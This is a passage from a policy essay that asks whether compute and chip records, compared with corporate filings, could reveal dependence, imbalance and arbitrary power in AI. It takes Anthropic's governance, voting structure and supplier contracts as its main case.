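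The securities filing gives a partial answer. According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Contractually, most customers can leave Anthropic far more easily than Anthropic can leave Google. This limits Anthropic's power over them, because it owes its suppliers enormous sums even if customers go elsewhere. But a hospital that can cancel tomorrow may still need a year to rebuild its systems around another model. Anthropic has also been offering businesses discounts for multi-year contracts they can't cancel, which would make leaving harder.

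Customers also depend on suppliers they have no contract with. In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed "difficulties with compute" for the usage limits that had frustrated customers, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison quoted a user of xAI's models who vowed never to depend on the company's products again. Willison wondered whether xAI had been running those models at Colossus 1. A cloud record could show whether it had, but not how hard it is for a user to switch to another model.

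### Imbalance: what the chips can show

Complete records would be most useful for assessing imbalance. An assessor could establish whether Google DeepMind has more compute than OpenAI, and how much compute each company uses for models nobody else can run. Corporate filings are a poor substitute. Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments range from $417 billion to $895.4 billion. The lower figure, reported in October in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), covers leases for compute and infrastructure. The higher figure comes from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The totals differ partly because they include different contracts and come from different versions of the filing. All of them are promises to spend money over many years, so they don't show how many chips Anthropic has today.

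Compute records would also show that almost no customer could build a replacement for Claude. A company using a million H100-equivalents is far more able to build such a model than a hospital with no AI chips, and no estimate of algorithmic efficiency is likely to change that.

Lovett, however, asks what each side can do to the other, and that doesn't always depend on who has more chips. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models, although a register of training runs might have shown no government model. SpaceX's power over Anthropic comes partly from chips that a cloud record would list under Anthropic's name. If the assessor counted those chips only as Anthropic's strength, they would miss that SpaceX can take them away.

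### Arbitrariness: who can say no?

Chip records don't contain the rules that constrain a company. Anthropic's most important ones are on the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board, and the founders' share decides the remaining seats. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9% of the general votes, so they can't outvote the founders even if they all vote together.

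If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the split of the public vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. So any four founders who do agree can apparently outvote every other shareholder on these matters. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

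Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting stock in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon. Amazon's influence over Anthropic comes from the computing contract and the financing, so someone who looked only at shareholder votes would conclude that Amazon had almost none.

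The trust is a check on the founders because they can't choose most of the board by themselves. It is also hard to examine. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls it opaque. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from shortly before Anthropic filed its S-1, loops (2026) notes that the agreement governing the trust was not public and that the trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees would support it in a dispute.

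Formal votes can also overstate a board's power. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has one legal duty to outsiders. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But Delaware law generally lets only shareholders with a sizeable stake sue to enforce this duty. A hospital that loses access to a model can't rely on this duty, and neither can a patient whose treatment the model helped to plan. The patient isn't a customer, so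 they have no contract to cancel. By Lovett's standard, Anthropic's published voting rules constrain some of its decisions. Pettit would ask whether the people subject to those decisions share in controlling them, and mostly they don't. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that neither buying shares nor paying for a subscription gives users a say in Claude's rules.

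Anthropic's suppliers can have arbitrary power too. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was not in the formal press release. If the contract let SpaceX alone judge what harms humanity, SpaceX could withdraw a large part of a rival's computing capacity almost at will. The notice period in Anthropic's filing is a much better protection, because both companies know the rule and can plan for it.

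### What each record would reveal

The table applies the perfect records to the facts about Anthropic.

| Fact | Training report | Cloud record | Location check | Usage disclosure | Corporate filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips Anthropic uses | No | Usually | No | No | In part |
| Each supplier's share of those chips | No | Yes | No | No | Only in dollars |
| When SpaceX can end its contracts | No | No | No | No | Yes |
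| Which suppliers also invest in or lend to Anthropic | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The founders' 50.1% of votes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The trust's power over the board | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compute behind each Claude model | Yes | Upper limit | No | In part | No |
| Compute used to run unreleased models | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| What it would cost a customer to switch | No | No | No | No | No |

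A location check adds little because nobody disputes where these chips are. It would be more useful for checking a company suspected of having hidden or smuggled chips.

Corporate filings also have gaps. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Complete cloud records would fill that gap. They would also cover developers that have never sold shares to the public and so have never had to publish a prospectus.

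New York's disclosure statements may reveal little about who owns a developer. A publicly traded developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that gives them a majority of the votes but no claim on profits. If the state's new office doesn't count those votes as ownership, Anthropic may have no owners to name.

### Could a good record at least narrow the list?

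Defenders of compute data could reply that it only has to help an assessor decide which organisations to examine, not measure domination. Building frontier models takes a great deal of research compute, even if some of the best models take less than 10^26 operations to train. A complete list of the organisations with the most compute should therefore include almost everyone who can build a frontier model.

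The list would be short. By Epoch AI's estimates, between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If an assessor set the cutoff at 100,000, then even if those organisations used all the chips in the world, there could be no more than

16,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 160 organisations

The true number was certainly much lower, since the largest developers each used far more than 100,000. An assessor could go through such a list, set aside the companies that mostly use their compute to rank videos, and ask the others about their contracts and voting rules. The list might also reveal a secret government project, which no securities filing would. This is a strong argument for collecting the data.

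The first difficulty is that anyone can download an open-weight model. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips could hold it. Four standard servers, with 32 chips in total, would leave some room for the calculations. They would draw about 41 kilowatts, less than a tenth of the level at which a European data centre has to report. A university could therefore hold a very capable model that another organisation had spent a great deal of money to train.

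A university's ability to download an open-weight model matters less for concentrated power than it first seems to, because its rivals can download the same model. A hospital can too, which gives it an alternative if its supplier raises prices or withdraws a model. Open weights can therefore reduce dependence on suppliers, but compute records would not show that they had. Chips still matter, because an organisation with 100,000 of them can run many more copies of the model than the university can, and run them for longer.

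Stolen weights are a more serious problem for the argument. A thief would gain a capability that almost nobody else had, without its own training run or cloud contract, and training records would still identify the developer. But the thief would need a lot of compute to keep up. Anthropic's charts included three new unreleased models between August and November 2026, so a copy stolen in August might have been well behind by Christmas. Large amounts of compute are close to necessary for building frontier models and staying at the frontier, but a thief could hold a frontier model for a few months without them.

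A few months could be enough to do serious harm, and lowering the reporting cutoff wouldn't solve the problem. The thief would not be on the list with a cutoff of 100,000 chips, and a cutoff of 32 would bring in so many universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses with a few servers that the thief would be hard to pick out.
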